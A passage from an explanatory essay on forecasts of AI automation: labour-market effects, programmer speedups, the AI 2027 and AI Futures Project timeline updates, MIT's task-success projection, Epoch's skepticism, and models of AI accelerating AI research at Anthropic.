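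Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the fall, and other researchers dispute that it did. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no such pattern, which is evidence against a long-running trend as the cause. Remote work could explain up to about half of the fall.

Most of the decline came from office support and especially customer service. Technical occupations, where AI's abilities advanced the most, contributed little. If employment followed the software horizon, programmers would have been among the first to lose their jobs. Demand for software may be growing as it gets cheaper, or companies may still need programmers to decide what to build and check the results.

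Effects on output are harder to see. Experiments have found productivity gains in particular jobs. Lee (2026), in *Position*, cites a customer support study in which less experienced workers gained the most. But Lee warns that such experiments provide little evidence of how fast AI will spread or how the wider economy will adjust. Companies may have to redesign jobs and workflows before they see larger gains.

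Estimates of how much AI speeds up work vary widely even for programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study in which AI sped developers up by 4% to 20%. METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about fourfold. US output would rise by about 1.3% under fixed proportions if everyone in Computer and Mathematical occupations worked 20% faster, and by 6% if they worked four times as fast and the time saved went into other work.

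### Three forecasts and what they rest on

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project, the organization behind it, continues to compare it with actual events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August, the project's estimate of the pace was 70% to 90%.

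The AI Futures Project's forecasts used to depend on METR's software horizon. They centered on the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for that point from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new task set and newly measured models. In August, the group gave the horizon less weight because it is unclear how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough.

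They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at twofold and assumed that the gain, meaning the speedup minus one, doubles every five months. An automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

By November the forecast had moved much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. The forecast changed mainly because of METR's finding about the pace of progress at Anthropic.

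These forecasts relied on METR's software tasks, then on the speed of programmers at AI companies, and then on the pace of AI progress at one company. None of this evidence measures accounting or legal work. In the August update, Lifland noted that the group's model assumes training data improve in step with algorithms, and guessed that modeling data separately would lengthen the forecast a bit. The delay could be longer in occupations where good training data are scarce and experts have to grade the work.

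The MIT projection for 2030 uses much broader evidence. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) extend the trend on text tasks from thousands of O\*NET entries. They project success rates of 88% to 97% at the lowest acceptable quality, 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average worker's. They contrast their results with *AI 2027* and conclude that governments still have time to prepare for the effects on jobs.

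A high success rate on separate tasks doesn't mean that AI can do the job. An AI that succeeds on 93% of tasks would succeed on ten in a row only 48% of the time, so somebody would have to check the work. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so going from 93% to 99% would take another six to eight years. Their projection covers only self-contained text tasks. They treat it as an upper bound, which holds only if automated AI research doesn't push progress above its past pace.

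Epoch AI was skeptical soon after METR published its chart, when the longest horizon was about an hour. It asked why AI hadn't automated most email, since most emails take less than an hour to write. One reason it gave was that horizons depend heavily on the field. METR's method, applied to chess, would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, but those computers couldn't do office work. Epoch also pointed out that a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and that answering emails can require context. To answer one about a possible job, an AI would need to know whether the recipient was interested and when they were free.

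This skeptical case is an argument against reading the chart as a forecast, and it doesn't include a date. The reliability argument has weakened as horizons have grown. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, an AI's 99% horizon is about 1/200 of its 50% horizon. The 99% horizon was therefore 18 seconds when the 50% horizon was an hour, and is 12 minutes now that the 50% horizon is about 40 hours. The real 99% horizon is probably shorter, because METR's method seems to overstate horizons at high success rates. The context argument has held up better. Developers can give an AI access to a calendar fairly easily, but for it to know what people agreed in a corridor, someone would have to record the conversation, and many people would object to that. Epoch itself put more trust in METR's doubling time than in the length of the horizon.

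### If AI automates AI research

Someone who thinks AI will soon transform the whole economy can accept most of these objections and still expect them not to matter for long. AI is improving fastest at software, and AI research is largely software work. If AI takes over that research, progress should speed up, and the faster research could then fix AI's weaknesses in every other field.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, and works backward to estimate how much AI must be helping the researchers.

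AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so a two- to threefold acceleration takes four to nine times as much work. Improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes about ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff say that the company's internal models speed them up about 12-fold. If the acceleration leads to further acceleration, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

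The square-root rule also makes an assumption about bottlenecks, that σ between researchers and experiments is 1. Tadepalli cites estimates by Whitfill and Wu that put σ at 2.58 or at about zero, depending on which experiments count. If σ were zero, faster researchers would only wait longer for their experiments, and no speedup in their work could double the pace of progress. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, experiments can't be limiting progress there that strictly.

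It is less certain whether the acceleration would sustain itself. Tadepalli's model keeps the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, so AI has to meet two conditions. It has to take over research tasks fast enough, and the computing power needed to run it has to fall fast enough for the same chips to supply more and more automated researchers. In simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, AI met the first condition in 85% of runs, the second in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The 85% also depends on the growth of METR's software horizon and the lengths of METR's tasks, so the model assumes that AI research resembles METR's tests.

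Faster research would shorten any delay between software and other occupations. If a paralegal horizon were three doublings behind the software horizon and both grew twice as fast, the delay would fall from 11 months to about five. Automated researchers could also work on the causes of the delay, for example by building AI graders that can tell a sound legal memo from a merely plausible one, or training methods that need fewer examples. But they would still have to wait for some answers, such as whether a client was right to settle, if those take a year to emerge. METR's measure of Anthropic's progress is an internal version of Epoch's index, which consists mostly of math, science and programming tests, so the acceleration METR found may be smaller in fields where results are hard to check.

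Suppose automated research succeeds anyway, and by the end of 2027 AI can do every task that people can do remotely. Law firms would still have to give it access to their files, and somebody would have to take responsibility for its advice. If all of this work became free, US output could rise by at most 54% under fixed proportions, or threefold with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. To reach either figure, the people who used to do the work would have to move into jobs that AI still couldn't do, most of which require being there in person. Robots could raise the limit further, but only once they were able to do those jobs.
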